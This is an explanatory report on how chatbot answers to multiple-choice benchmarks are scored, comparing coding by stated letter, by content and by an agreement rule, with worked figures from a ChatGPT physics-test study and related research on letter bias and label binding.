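# Scoring chatbot answers to multiple-choice questions by stated letter or by content

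## How a free-text answer becomes a score

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers put to an AI model to measure what it knows or how well it reasons. The score is normally the percentage of questions the model gets right. Chatbots answer in sentences rather than by marking a form, so a person or a program has to decide which option each answer picked. This is usually obvious, but sometimes the chatbot names the letter of one option and describes the content of another, and the scorer has to choose which to count. Polverini, Melin and colleagues (2024) tried both methods in *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*, and the choice changed two ChatGPT scores by 7.2 and 10.5 percentage points.

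### Items, keys and accuracy

MMLU, a widely used benchmark with questions from 57 subjects, is stored as a table. *Solvers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, shows a typical row. The question asks for the degree of a field extension (university algebra), columns A to D hold 0, 4, 2 and 6, and the last column holds the letter B.

That whole row, question and options together, is an *item*. A, B, C and D are the *option letters*. The *option content* is everything in an option except its letter, here a number. The *key* is the option that counts as correct, here the one with the letter B and the content 4. Content can also be a picture. In the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment, the physics test that Polverini and colleagues used, 14 of the 31 items have options that contain arrows, graphs or drawings.

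The letter is only a label. UK AISI's software, Inspect, can shuffle the options before showing them to a model. If this moves the correct answer, 4, from B to D, Inspect changes the key to D, but the algebra problem stays the same. Within any one presentation of an item, each letter should belong to exactly one content, so it makes no difference whether the benchmark's file stores the key as "B" or "4", though Inspect requires the letter. The difference between letter and content matters only when a model's response pairs a letter with another option's content.

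Evaluators give one point for each item on which the model's chosen option matches the answer key, and zero otherwise. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring methods borrowed from education, traces this "number-right" scoring back to 1916. Some educational tests instead deduct points for wrong guesses or give part credit for ruling options out, but AI benchmarks have mostly kept number-right scoring. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of items. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, one item accounts for about half a percentage point, so changing ten verdicts from wrong to right raises accuracy by about five percentage points. A model that guessed at random would get about 25%.

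Where in this calculation does the scorer's decision sit? Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write it out in a way that makes the place visible. Let *f* be the model. Given question *q* and its list of options *C*, the model produces a text *t*:

tᵢ = f(qᵢ, Cᵢ)

The small *i* just numbers the items. Next comes the *extraction rule*, *s*, which turns the text into one chosen option ĉ:

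ĉᵢ = s(tᵢ)

Only then does anyone compare the chosen option with the key, *a*. Over *n* items the accuracy is

Acc(f, s) = (1/n) × Σ 1(ĉᵢ = aᵢ)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and Σ adds these up over all the items.

Accuracy has two arguments, *f* and *s*. A model's accuracy on GPQA is always its accuracy under some extraction rule, although people talk about it as a property of the model alone. Changing the rule can change the number even when the model's answers stay the same.

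The key *a* does not appear inside *s*. The scorer first determines what the model chose, then whether that choice was right. Anyone who uses the key to interpret a garbled response is no longer extracting an answer, so Molfese and colleagues had their human annotators work without seeing the keys. A rule that looks only for a letter needs only the response text, as in the formula, but a rule that goes by content also needs the option list *C*, because nobody can tell which option "4" refers to without it.

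### Why chatbot answers need extraction

A student taking a multiple-choice exam marks one box for each question, and the marking machine reads only that box, even if there is a page of reasoning next to it. A student who has the right answer in mind but accidentally marks the wrong letter loses the point, and nobody finds out why.

A chatbot's reasoning and its chosen answer appear in the same text. Polverini and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a screenshot of each question, and it responded with a step-by-step argument, usually stating a letter at the very end. The scorer can therefore see when the letter doesn't match the reasoning.

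An evaluator can score a model without reading any text it writes. Language models produce text in small chunks, called tokens, and compute a probability for every candidate for the next token. The evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:", look up the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, and take the most probable letter. This always produces a letter, but as Molfese and colleagues point out, the method cannot handle a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and written reasoning generally makes models more accurate. Evaluators who want the benefit of the reasoning have to let the model write free text and then extract the answer from it.

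Most of them do this with a program that searches for patterns. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, gives a fully published example in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The prompt includes an instruction to end with a line such as "Answer: A", and the program looks for that line. If the line is missing, the program tries eight fallback patterns, including "answer is B" and a capital letter followed by a full stop. If a pattern matches more than once, the program takes the last match, because models sometimes correct an earlier answer.

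Even rules that look only for letters can give different results. One fallback in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) takes the first isolated letter in the final sentence. For a response that ends "so it is not B but C", this yields B, while Artificial Analysis' patterns yield C. This difference resembles a bug, and most people would choose C. Conflicts between letter and content are harder to settle because there are reasons to accept either reading.

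Some responses contain no answer to extract. The model may refuse, reach its length limit mid-argument, or conclude that none of the options is correct. A response is coded *not answered*, or N, when the rule in use yields no single option. Polverini and colleagues counted N as wrong. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect models that handle images, does the same after a second language model has also failed to find an answer. An unanswered item therefore earns no point but stays in the denominator of the score.

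### Three rules for one response

Take an item that asks for the capital of France:

- A) Berlin
- B) Madrid
- C) Paris
- D) Rome

Suppose the answer key is C and a model responds, "The capital of France is A. Paris". Molfese and colleagues include this simple example in a table illustrating the kinds of invalid answers that models give.

Under *coding by letter*, the scorer takes the letter that the model states as its answer, whatever content the model attaches to it. Here the letter is A, which stands for Berlin, so the scorer marks the response wrong. Pattern-matching programs generally work this way. For example, Artificial Analysis' fallback patterns extract the A from "A." in the response and ignore "Paris".

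Under *coding by content*, the scorer takes the option that matches the answer the model gives in words, whatever letter the model states. For example, if the correct option is C, Paris, and the model says the answer is Paris, the scorer marks the response right. Polverini and colleagues, who introduced the comparison with coding by letter, call this "coding by meaning".

The *agreement rule* counts an answer as valid only if its letter and content point to the same option. Here they point to A and C, so the scorer records N and the response gets no credit. Molfese and colleagues had their annotators follow this rule by marking such responses "[No valid answer]" and giving as the reason an inconsistency in *label binding*, a model's ability to keep each option letter attached to the right content.

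Coding by letter and the agreement rule both give the Paris response zero points, so it has the same effect on the final percentage under either method. But coding by letter records that the model chose Berlin as the capital of France, while the agreement rule records that it made no usable choice. The letter-based record will mislead anyone who later reviews the errors to find gaps in the model's knowledge, whereas the agreement rule's record will only leave them without information.

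A response that receives different codes under coding by letter and coding by content is a *mismatch*. It is tempting to think of every mismatch as a right answer with a slip of the pen, but the Paris response is only one of the forms a mismatch can take. A few invented variations on it show the others:

| Response | By letter | By content | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is C. Paris" | C, right | C, right | C, right |
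| "The capital of France is A. Paris" | A, wrong | C, right | N, wrong |
| "The capital of France is C. Berlin" | C, right | A, wrong | N, wrong |
| "The capital of France is A. Madrid" | A, wrong | B, wrong | N, wrong |

The answer "C. Berlin" gets the point under coding by letter and loses it under coding by content. Coding by content can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it, depending on whether the model more often pairs the right letter with the wrong content or the right content with the wrong letter. "A. Madrid" is also a mismatch, but it is wrong under both methods and doesn't affect the difference between the scores. The two scores can therefore differ by at most the share of mismatches in a set of responses, and may differ by much less. On responses that give both a letter and content, the agreement rule can never produce a higher score than either of the other two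 methods.

Some responses give only a letter or only content. "The capital of France is Paris" has no letter, so a strict letter coder has to record N for an answer that any reader would call correct. A bare "C" has no content, but hardly anyone would want to call it unanswered, so in practice a content coder looks up C in the option list. Molfese and colleagues' annotators accepted "The correct answer is B", and they also accepted answers that the model only implied, provided the reasoning was coherent. Their requirement that letter and content agree mattered only when the two conflicted. The names of the three rules don't specify how to code these cases, and two people who both say they code by content may well handle them differently.

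A response's letter and content can agree even when its conclusion contradicts its reasoning. Molfese and colleagues quote a model's response to a question about which continent most Venus figurines (small prehistoric statues) have been found on. The options included "A. Europe" and "B. Africa". The response argued at some length for Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". If content means the stated final answer, coding by letter and coding by content both give B. Molfese and colleagues' annotators still had to reject the response, but under a separate heading for conflicting answers.

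### Prompt wording and wrong keys

The wording of the prompt also affects multiple-choice scores, and its effect is easy to confuse with that of the extraction rule. A new prompt changes *t*, the text the model produces, while a new extraction rule changes only how the scorer interprets that text. A scorer can therefore try a different extraction rule on saved responses, but has to run the model on every question again to try a different prompt.

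Evaluators use various names for this distinction. *Check The Scoreboard* separates the "response mode", which the prompt sets, from the "scoring rule", and includes a control prompt that is only reworded, to measure the effect of rewording by itself. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the terms "task settings" and "scoring settings". It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI systems. Under the guide, evaluators may adapt the prompt to each model to see the best each can do, but they should judge all outputs by the same criteria.

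Published scores seldom let readers separate the effect of the prompt from that of the extraction rule this cleanly, because two groups that test the same model tend to differ in both. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, complains that those who administer benchmarks often don't report which prompt they used, which makes it hard to tell why scores differ.

The answer key can also be wrong. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) shows an item from LVBench, a benchmark about videos, that asks which words appear on the screen. Options A and D both read "RACE TO RESCUE", but only D is the key, so a model that answers A gives the correct words and gets no point. No extraction rule can fix this, because coding by letter gives A, which is scored as wrong, and coding by content matches both options with no way to choose between them. The item itself is faulty,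 so the remedy is to accept both letters or drop it.

Corrections to answer keys are routine. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 keys in one revision of its long-document reading test, which has 100 questions with open answers instead of options. It also added grading instructions and named a new model as the grader, and it warns that old and new scores are not directly comparable. If a model's score differs between the two versions, the totals alone can't show how much of the difference comes from the keys. Likewise, measuring how a change from letter to content affects a score only works on one set of saved responses, with one set of keys.

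## The same answers scored both ways

Polverini and colleagues saved every answer that two versions of ChatGPT gave to a physics test and coded them all, first by letter and then by content, using the same key both times. The test, the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment (BEMA), checks whether university students understand basic ideas about charges, fields, circuits and magnets. All but one of its 31 items come with a picture.

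The scores below come from older models and don't show how well current chatbots do physics. ChatGPT-4 answered the questions in April 2024 and ChatGPT-4o in May 2024, and a model from the following year scored above 90% on the same test. The method is still useful because it works on any saved set of answers and shows how much of a score depends on the extraction rule.

### Collecting and coding the answers

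The researchers took screenshots showing each item's question, picture and answer options. They put items that share a picture into one screenshot, so the 31 items fitted into 22 images. They uploaded each image without typing any instruction, such as to finish with a letter or to say if no option was right.

Every upload went into a new chat with ChatGPT's memory off, so one run could not influence the next, although items in the same screenshot shared a chat. ChatGPT-4 received each image 60 times, but ChatGPT-4o received each only 30 times because collecting the data took so long. Counting one answer per item per upload, that makes 1,860 answers from ChatGPT-4 and 930 from ChatGPT-4o.

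A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run is weak evidence of how well it does on an item. Each question was therefore asked 60 times. A model's score on an item is the percentage of runs in which it got the item right, so 45 right answers in 60 runs give 75%. The score on the whole test is the average of the 31 item scores. Each item is worth about 3.2 percentage points of the total, which helps trace a change in the total to particular items. The two averages have standard errors of 0.8 and 1.1 points, which are small compared with the changes reported below.

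The researchers first coded the answers by letter, recording N for 5.5% of ChatGPT-4's answers and 3.2% of ChatGPT-4o's. They then coded the answers by content.

The paper's example is a ChatGPT-4o response to items 21 and 22, where the answers are directions. For item 21 the model wrote "to the left", so the content code is E, the option that means left. For item 22 it wrote "down and to the left". None of the options points that way, so the content code is N and the response counts as no answer, whatever letter the model put beside it.

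The second pass takes more judgement than the first, and Polverini and colleagues give no figure for how often two coders would have assigned the same content codes. (They do report 89% agreement between coders, but for a different job, sorting ChatGPT-4o's difficulties into types.)

### Two scores for each model

| Model | By letter | By content | Change in points | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
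| ChatGPT-4 | 50.2% | 60.7% | +10.5 | 26.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.0% | +7.2 | 10.8% |

Scoring by content instead of by stated letter produced a net gain of about 195 correct answers out of 1,860 for ChatGPT-4 and about 67 out of 930 for ChatGPT-4o.

The gains from scoring by content instead of by letter varied widely across items. ChatGPT-4's score rose on 18 items, fell on 5 and stayed the same on 8. On item 20 it rose from 0% to 100%, because the model described the correct answer in all 60 runs but gave the wrong letter each time. The options in this item are arrows with letters next to them. Ten BEMA items use this layout, and the researchers suspect that the model misreads it.

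Item 4 fell by 40 points. ChatGPT-4 had often stated the right letter for this item, but in most of those responses it described a wrong answer. The other four items that fell each lost 6 points or less.

ChatGPT-4's 10.5-point rise doesn't depend on one unusual item. Each item is worth 3.2 points of the total, so item 20 accounts for 3.2 points of the rise, while item 4 lowers it by 1.3. The other 17 items that went up must have added about 8.6 points together, which means their own scores rose by roughly 16 points on average.

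ChatGPT-4o's rise comes closer to doing so. Its score went up on 16 items, stayed the same on 14 and fell slightly on item 22, but item 31 alone accounted for 3.1 of the 7.2 points. One item can add at most 3.2 points, so the model must have gone from almost always wrong on item 31 to always right, a change in about 29 of the 30 runs. The options are six graphs of a voltmeter's reading over time. ChatGPT-4o described the right curve every time but then failed to pick out the graph that showed it. Without item 31, the average gain would have been about 4.2 points. The rule's apparent effect can depend heavily on whether a test contains an item like this.

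### What the choice does to comparisons

People usually compare benchmark scores to find out whether a new model beats the old one, or whether a model beats people.

ChatGPT-4o led ChatGPT-4 by 9.6 percentage points when scored by letter and by 6.3 when scored by content, a reduction of about a third. ChatGPT-4o stays ahead as long as both models are scored the same way. But if one group had tested ChatGPT-4 and scored it by content, and another had tested ChatGPT-4o and scored it by letter, ChatGPT-4 would have come out ahead, 60.7% to 59.8%.

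Polverini and colleagues compared the models with 12,214 students in an introductory university course on electricity and magnetism, who averaged 53.4%. ChatGPT-4 scored 3.2 points below the students by letter and 7.3 points above them by content. These two differences are calculated from the paper's figures. The researchers describe both models' letter scores as similar to the student average, and they compare only ChatGPT-4o with the students in detail. ChatGPT-4o scored 6.4 points higher than the students by letter and 13.6 points higher by content. It is a separate question whether a content score can fairly be compared with the marks of students who had to choose a letter.

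The student average also varies. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System on Multisubject Physics Concept Inventories* (Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues, 2025) lists three other averages for students who took BEMA after a course: 42%, 43% and 61%. Both ChatGPT models score above the first two under either rule. ChatGPT-4o scores below 61% by letter and above it by content, while ChatGPT-4 scores below it both ways, though only just by content. The choice of rule changes the result whenever the student average lies between a model's two scores.

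The scoring method can also decide whether the model or the students did better on a single item. Polverini and colleagues name six items on which ChatGPT-4o beat the students by more than 50 points. Item 31 is one of them, and the claim holds for it when answers are scored by content. When they are scored by letter, the model got about 3% on item 31, well below the students, who averaged at least 16% on every item.

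The researchers then looked for the model's weaknesses in the 14 items on which its content score was below its average of 67%. Item 31 is not among them, though it would have been one of the lowest-scoring items on the test if scored by letter. So the scoring rule affects which weaknesses researchers examine, as well as the score they report.

### Four cells

Two total scores don't show which answers earned the points. For that, every answer has to go into one of four cells:

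| | Right by content | Wrong by content |
|---|---|---|
| Right by letter | Both right | Letter only |
| Wrong by letter | Content only | Neither |

"A. Paris", in the example about the capital of France, belongs under "content only", and "C. Berlin" under "letter only". Each score is the sum of two cells:

Score by letter = both right + letter only

Score by content = both right + content only

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the answers that were right both ways:

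Score by content − score by letter = content only − letter only

So ChatGPT-4's 10.5-point gain is the difference between its content-only and letter-only answers. A model with equal numbers of both would get the same score under either rule, and the totals would not show that the rules disagreed on any answers.

Mismatches like "A. Madrid" belong in the "neither" cell, so the mismatch rate only puts a ceiling on the other two kinds together:

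Content only + letter only ≤ mismatch rate

Because 26.8% of ChatGPT-4's answers were mismatched, switching scoring methods could have changed its score by up to 26.8 points in either direction. The score changed by 10.5 points, about two-fifths of the maximum. ChatGPT-4o's score changed by 7.2 points out of a possible 10.8, or two-thirds. Applying that proportion to ChatGPT-4 would have predicted a gain of almost 18 points.

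Together, though, the mismatch rate and the two scores limit how large the "content only" and "letter only" groups can be. For ChatGPT-4, content only exceeds letter only by 10.5 percentage points, and their sum is at most 26.8%. Content only is therefore at most (26.8 + 10.5) / 2 = 18.65% of all answers, and letter only at most (26.8 − 10.5) / 2 = 8.15%. Both reach these maximums if no mismatched answer was wrong both ways. Their minimums are 10.5% for content only and zero for letter only, with all the remaining mismatches in the "neither" cell.

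This gives a range for the agreement rule, which Polverini and colleagues didn't apply. Under that rule, only answers in the "both right" cell earn points (assuming the scorer accepts a bare letter or a bare description where nothing conflicts with it). The agreement score is the letter score minus the share of answers where only the letter is right, so for ChatGPT-4 it lies between about 42% (50.2 − 8.15) and 50%.

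Item 4 trims the upper end a little. A score can't fall by 40 points on an item unless at least 40% of the answers to it were right by letter only. On one item out of 31, that is 1.3% of all answers, and so the agreement score can be no higher than 48.9%. The same steps for ChatGPT-4o, which has no item like that, give the second column:

| Share of all answers | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
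| Both right (the agreement score) | 42.1–48.9% | 58.0–59.8% |
| Letter only | 1.3–8.2% | 0–1.8% |
| Content only | 11.8–18.7% | 7.2–9.0% |
| Neither | 31.2–38.0% | 31.2–33.0% |

Even with these loose ranges, ChatGPT-4 is certainly below the average of the 12,214 students under the agreement rule, and ChatGPT-4o is certainly above it. The gap between the two models would be between 9 and 18 points, compared with 6.3 by content. The agreement rule does not land between the other two because it penalises mismatches, and ChatGPT-4 had two and a half times as many as ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put the responses in an open repository, so anyone can count the cells and replace these ranges with exact figures.

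### Later studies

A few searches of arXiv and the web found no later study that scored the same answers once by letter and once by content, though there could be one in the medical literature. The figures of 10.5 and 7.2 points come from one test and two models from one company.

The same group scored by letter before the BEMA study and has since gone back to it. Polverini and Gregorcic (2024), in *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*, coded answers by letter and used the wording only when a chatbot gave no letter. Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, ran 15 models on 102 items from four physics tests, including BEMA, and scored only the final choice. They acknowledge that a model may have picked the right option for the wrong reasons "or vice versa", and suggest reanalysing the saved responses to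 find out.

Their BEMA results include 57.1% for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT-4o. The right figure to compare is 59.8%, the earlier study's score by letter, although the prompt and the version of the model were different. Using the 67.0% from that study instead would make it look as if the model had lost ten points.

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best BEMA score in the newer study, 91.9%. Coding by content could raise that by at most 8.1 points. No model scored above 51.5% on the optics test in the same study, so the rule could still make a large difference there.

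The closest study to a repeat is *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 21 physics items about relative motion to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, 30 times each, and coded whether the final letter in each of the 1,890 responses followed from the model's own reasoning. It nearly always did. The exceptions they describe all came from GPT-5.2, which ran with its reasoning mode off, and made up 17 of its 630 responses (2.7%).

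Twelve of the 17 answers concern a pendulum in free fall. GPT-5.2 concluded that the bob moves in a straight line, then selected "parabolic motion" as "the closest description". The correct answer is uniform circular motion, so these answers are wrong whether scored by letter or by reasoning. Of the other five, three could each gain at most one point and two could each lose at most one. Tufino and colleagues did not calculate a second score, but rescoring these cases could hardly have changed GPT-5.2's 73.3% by more than half a percentage point.

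The study can't show that newer models have stopped mixing up their letters, because it used a different test and the researchers also told the models to put the final letter in a field of its own.

Outside physics, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) also scored the same outputs twice in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*. They used 300 school maths problems and 300 short deduction problems, all in plain text. Each problem had five options, the last of which was "Something else". A program checked the final selection. People then read each output and gave credit only if every step of the reasoning was correct.

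| Model | Maths, selection | Maths, reasoning | Deduction, selection | Deduction, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 93.7% | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.7% | 81.0% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama3 8B | 66.7% | 81.0% | 59.0% | 66.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.3% | 54.9% | 39.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama3.2 1B | 11.7% | 47.0% | 20.7% | 28.3% |

Correct reasoning is a stricter standard than correct content, since a model can reach the right answer through a bad step. If every step is right, the answer should normally be right too, so scores by content would probably be at least as high as these reasoning scores. For GPT-3.5 on the maths problems, that would mean a gain of 11 points or more over the selection score. This is about the size of the effect in ChatGPT-4, and the maths problems have no pictures to misread. The scoring method also changes how models compare here, as GPT-3.5 leads Llama3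 8B by three points on selection in maths but is level with it on reasoning.

The gap grew much larger when Song and colleagues made "Something else" the right answer to every maths problem. GPT-3.5's reasoning score stayed at 80%, but its selection score fell to 16.7%. The models often chose the number closest to their own result instead of "Something else".

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a measure similar to the agreement rule. It scored 11 small open models on five benchmarks of questions with images, some of them multiple-choice. "Standard accuracy" counts every correct final answer. "Strict accuracy" counts a correct answer only if a second language model, working without the key, finds that the reasoning leads to that same answer. The difference between the two is the share of answers that were right although the reasoning pointed elsewhere, which resembles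 the "letter only" cell. Averaged over the benchmarks, this difference ranged from 1.15 points for the most consistent model to 5.55 for the least.

Those few points changed the order of the models. Vision-G1 scored higher than NoisyRollout on standard accuracy (53.9% to 52.4%) but lower on strict accuracy (48.4% to 50.7%). The drops tended to be larger on WeMath, the benchmark that Jia and colleagues describe as mostly multiple-choice. Two of the models lost 7.76 points each on it.

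## Why the letter and the content come apart

A chatbot's stated letter may not match the content of its answer because it misread a picture, copied the wrong letter, has a habit of answering "A", or reasoned its way to an answer that isn't among the options. The model picks the letter by mistake in some of these cases and on purpose in others, which matters when a scorer has to choose between letter and content. The response often, but not always, shows which of the causes below was responsible.

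### Misread layout

Polverini and colleagues think most of the mismatches in their physics test came from the layout of the answer options, usually where lettered arrows showed directions. A typed list puts each letter right before its content, but in a drawing a letter may be almost as close to the next arrow as to its own. Suppose several arrows fan out from one point and the model correctly works out that a force points left. If it then picks the neighbouring arrow's letter, it will write "to the left" but give the letter for "down and to the left".

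A second kind of mistake is possible when the options are graphs. When ChatGPT-4o described the right curve on item 31 but did not choose the matching graph, it may have attached a letter to the wrong graph. It may also have matched letters to graphs correctly but misread the curves, so that it could describe the right curve but not recognise it among the options. The written response looks the same either way, and coding by content gives the point in both cases.

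Misreading the picture in the question, unlike misreading the options, does not make the letter and the content disagree. Tufino and colleagues describe an item about a drone crossing a river while a boat passes. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 misread the drone's path as running partly along the boat's direction. It then applied the right physics to the misread path and chose the option that followed, so the letter and the content agreed but were both wrong.

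A wrong letter is a sign of a misread layout when it belongs to an option near the right one on the page. The same wrong pairing usually recurs across runs. On item 20, for instance, ChatGPT-4 never got the letter right. A scorer who can still query the model can type out the options as text and see whether the mismatches stop.

### Weak label binding

Even when the options are typed, so that there is no drawing to misread, the model must both find the right option and produce its letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called the second step "multiple choice symbol binding" and tested it by reordering the options. People usually give the same answer whatever the order, so a model with good symbol binding should too. GPT-3 changed its answer. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans in that order,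 it chose A, which was pizza. When the order was reversed, it chose A again, which was now French beans.

The full test gives the model each question with its options in every possible order, 24 for a question with four options, while the letters stay in place. The score is the share of orders in which the model chooses the content it picks most often. If it picks the same content in 18 of the 24 orders, it scores 75%. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option sits at A in six of the orders. The score doesn't depend on correctness, so a model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 100%.

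Robinson and colleagues ran this test on 100 science questions. The largest versions of Codex and InstructGPT, which OpenAI built by training GPT-3 further, gave very consistent answers. GPT-3 was about half as consistent, and GPT-2 and a smaller InstructGPT scored close to 25%. All of these models are now several generations old.

The test is an imperfect measure of binding because a model that can't decide between two options may switch between them when the order changes, even if it matches every letter to the right option. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found that this indecision explains much of the switching. The researchers put questions from 12 benchmarks to 41 versions of open models and rotated the options so that each one appeared once at every letter. The "flip rate", the share of questions on which the chosen content changed, tended strongly to fall as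 accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Flips also clustered on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities.

One of their examples asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3-mini answered A under all four rotations, so it chose heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. Content still influenced the model. In the three rotations it got wrong, the correct answer, heat, had 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, but the model's preference for the letter A was stronger.

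Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the step that binds a letter to the chosen content in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained simple classifiers to read the winning option from the models' internal activity. Then they reassigned the letters at random but kept the options in the same order, so that the third option might be labelled A. Just after the last option, the classifiers could identify the winning option's position but not its letter. The letter became readable only close to the point where the model had to answer. These models seem to choose the content first and attach a letter afterwards. If the second step fails, a model that has chosen the right option gives the wrong letter.

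Even when a question is typed and has no drawing to misread, a chatbot can argue for one option and name it but give another option's letter, as in "A. Paris" when Paris is listed under a different letter. This error seems rare, since Molfese and colleagues' annotators found only 2 label-binding errors in 1,000 text responses.

### A preference for certain letters

Some models tend to pick a particular letter whatever answer it stands for. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found this tendency across 20 models. They also report how six of the models scored when every correct answer was moved to the same letter. Llama 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answers in their original places, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to pick C, and its score rose from 67.2%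 to 74.2% when every correct answer was moved there.

Option A is normally listed first, so a preference for A could be a preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two with two experiments. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, and a preference for a position would no longer look like a preference for a letter. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the option's content, so that only a preference for position could remain.

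To measure the bias, they took the questions whose key was A, calculated the percentage the model got right, did the same for the other letters, and computed the standard deviation of those percentages. Zero means that the model does equally well wherever the right answer sits. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| | Bias, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Bias, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
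|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letters | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling barely changed the bias and removing the letters nearly eliminated it, so the letters were the main cause in this model. However, Llama 30B still had a marked bias without letters, and in Llama 2 70B removing them slightly increased the bias on both benchmarks. Position therefore also matters, but its effect varies between models.

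These experiments mostly read a letter off the model's first-token probabilities, so there was no written content to compare the letter with. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared that method with reading the models' written answers. The two choices differed in 10.2% of cases for Mistral 7B and 56.8% for Gemma 7B. These figures compare a choice based on probabilities with one based on text, whereas the mismatch rates in this report compare a stated letter with the content beside it. In three of the four models, the written answers showed less letter bias, so the early findings probably overstate the bias that someone scoring chatbot text will find.

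Current models show hardly any of the preference when they know the answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7% for GPT-5, from 97.9% to 98.0% for Claude Opus 4 and from 98.6% to 98.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these models get nearly every question right, which leaves few answers that a preference could make wrong. In two small models, shuffling changed 25–30% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in about equal numbers. Ku interprets this as random variation rather than a preference for any position.

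*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) set a harder test by hiding the questions of 400 legal items and showing models only the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred certain positions in the list, while GPT-5.6 chose among the four almost evenly. On video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found no statistically significant preference for "A" in GPT-5.6 Sol. Some recent models therefore still have a position preference, which appears when they have little else to base an answer on.

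Ok and colleagues can say more exactly how preference and hesitation combine. If every option appears once at every letter, questions on which the model keeps to one option add the same number of answers to each letter. Only the flipping questions can make the totals uneven, so

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the flipping answers

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a mild lean towards A can have the same overall figure as one that flips on 10% with a lean four times as strong. The flipping answers tended to land on the letters that the model favoured anyway.

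The prompt can also create a preference for one letter. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) gave 13 open models questions made of random words, where nobody can score above 25% except by luck. The prompt included five solved examples. When the researchers put every correct answer under the same letter, in both the examples and the test questions, some models scored above 95%. A few models' responses explicitly gave the example answers as the reason for the choice.

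Counting how often a chatbot chooses each letter can reveal a letter preference. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times in 50 questions, where an even spread would be 12 or 13 each. To explain mismatches, the count should cover only responses whose letter and content disagree. If D is far more common than the other letters in those responses, across unrelated questions, a preference for D is a better explanation than many separate slips. Neither the count nor reordering the options can show whether the preference is for the letter D or for the last place in the list, because D stays last.

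Letter preference and weak binding may be the same fault. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) argues that when a model picks a letter it favours over the correct option's letter, that is itself a failure to bind letter to content. On this view, the preference only determines which wrong letter the model gives.

### An argument for one option, a conclusion for another

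In the causes described so far, the model names its answer but gives the wrong letter. It can also argue for one option and then name another, with the matching letter. For example, the response that argued for Europe concluded "B. Africa".

Training may be part of the explanation. *VIDEOP2R* (2025), a paper on models that answer questions about videos, uses the term "think-answer mismatch" for a conflict between a model's reasoning and its final answer. In its example, the question asks how a statistical result changes when one student's test score rises from 79 to 89, and the model reasons correctly but gives the wrong final answer. The paper warns that training which rewards only the final answer can reinforce such inconsistency. Under that kind of training, a model earns the same reward for a right answer whether or not its reasoning supports it.

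Sometimes the letter doesn't match the content because the model makes an ordinary mistake in the last step. Song and colleagues found that in about 9% of a Llama model's multiple-choice outputs, the model calculated validly but then chose the wrong option. They attributed this to errors with decimals or units. For instance, a model might correctly get 0.25 metres and then choose "2.5 cm" instead of "25 cm".

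A scorer recognises these cases by comparing the last line with the argument above it. People can do this fairly reliably. Annotators for *VIDEOP2R* read only the reasoning in 400 responses, noted which answer it supported, and agreed 95% of the time. They disagreed mostly where the reasoning was unclear and the model seemed to be guessing.

### A conclusion that fits no option

A model may also reach an answer that isn't on the list. Like people sitting an exam, models then either go back to look for the mistake or pick the closest option. In Song and colleagues' maths problems, which always included the option "Something else", Gemma misunderstood that option in about 29% of its multiple-choice outputs and Llama in about 14%, recalculating repeatedly until the result matched one of the listed numbers.

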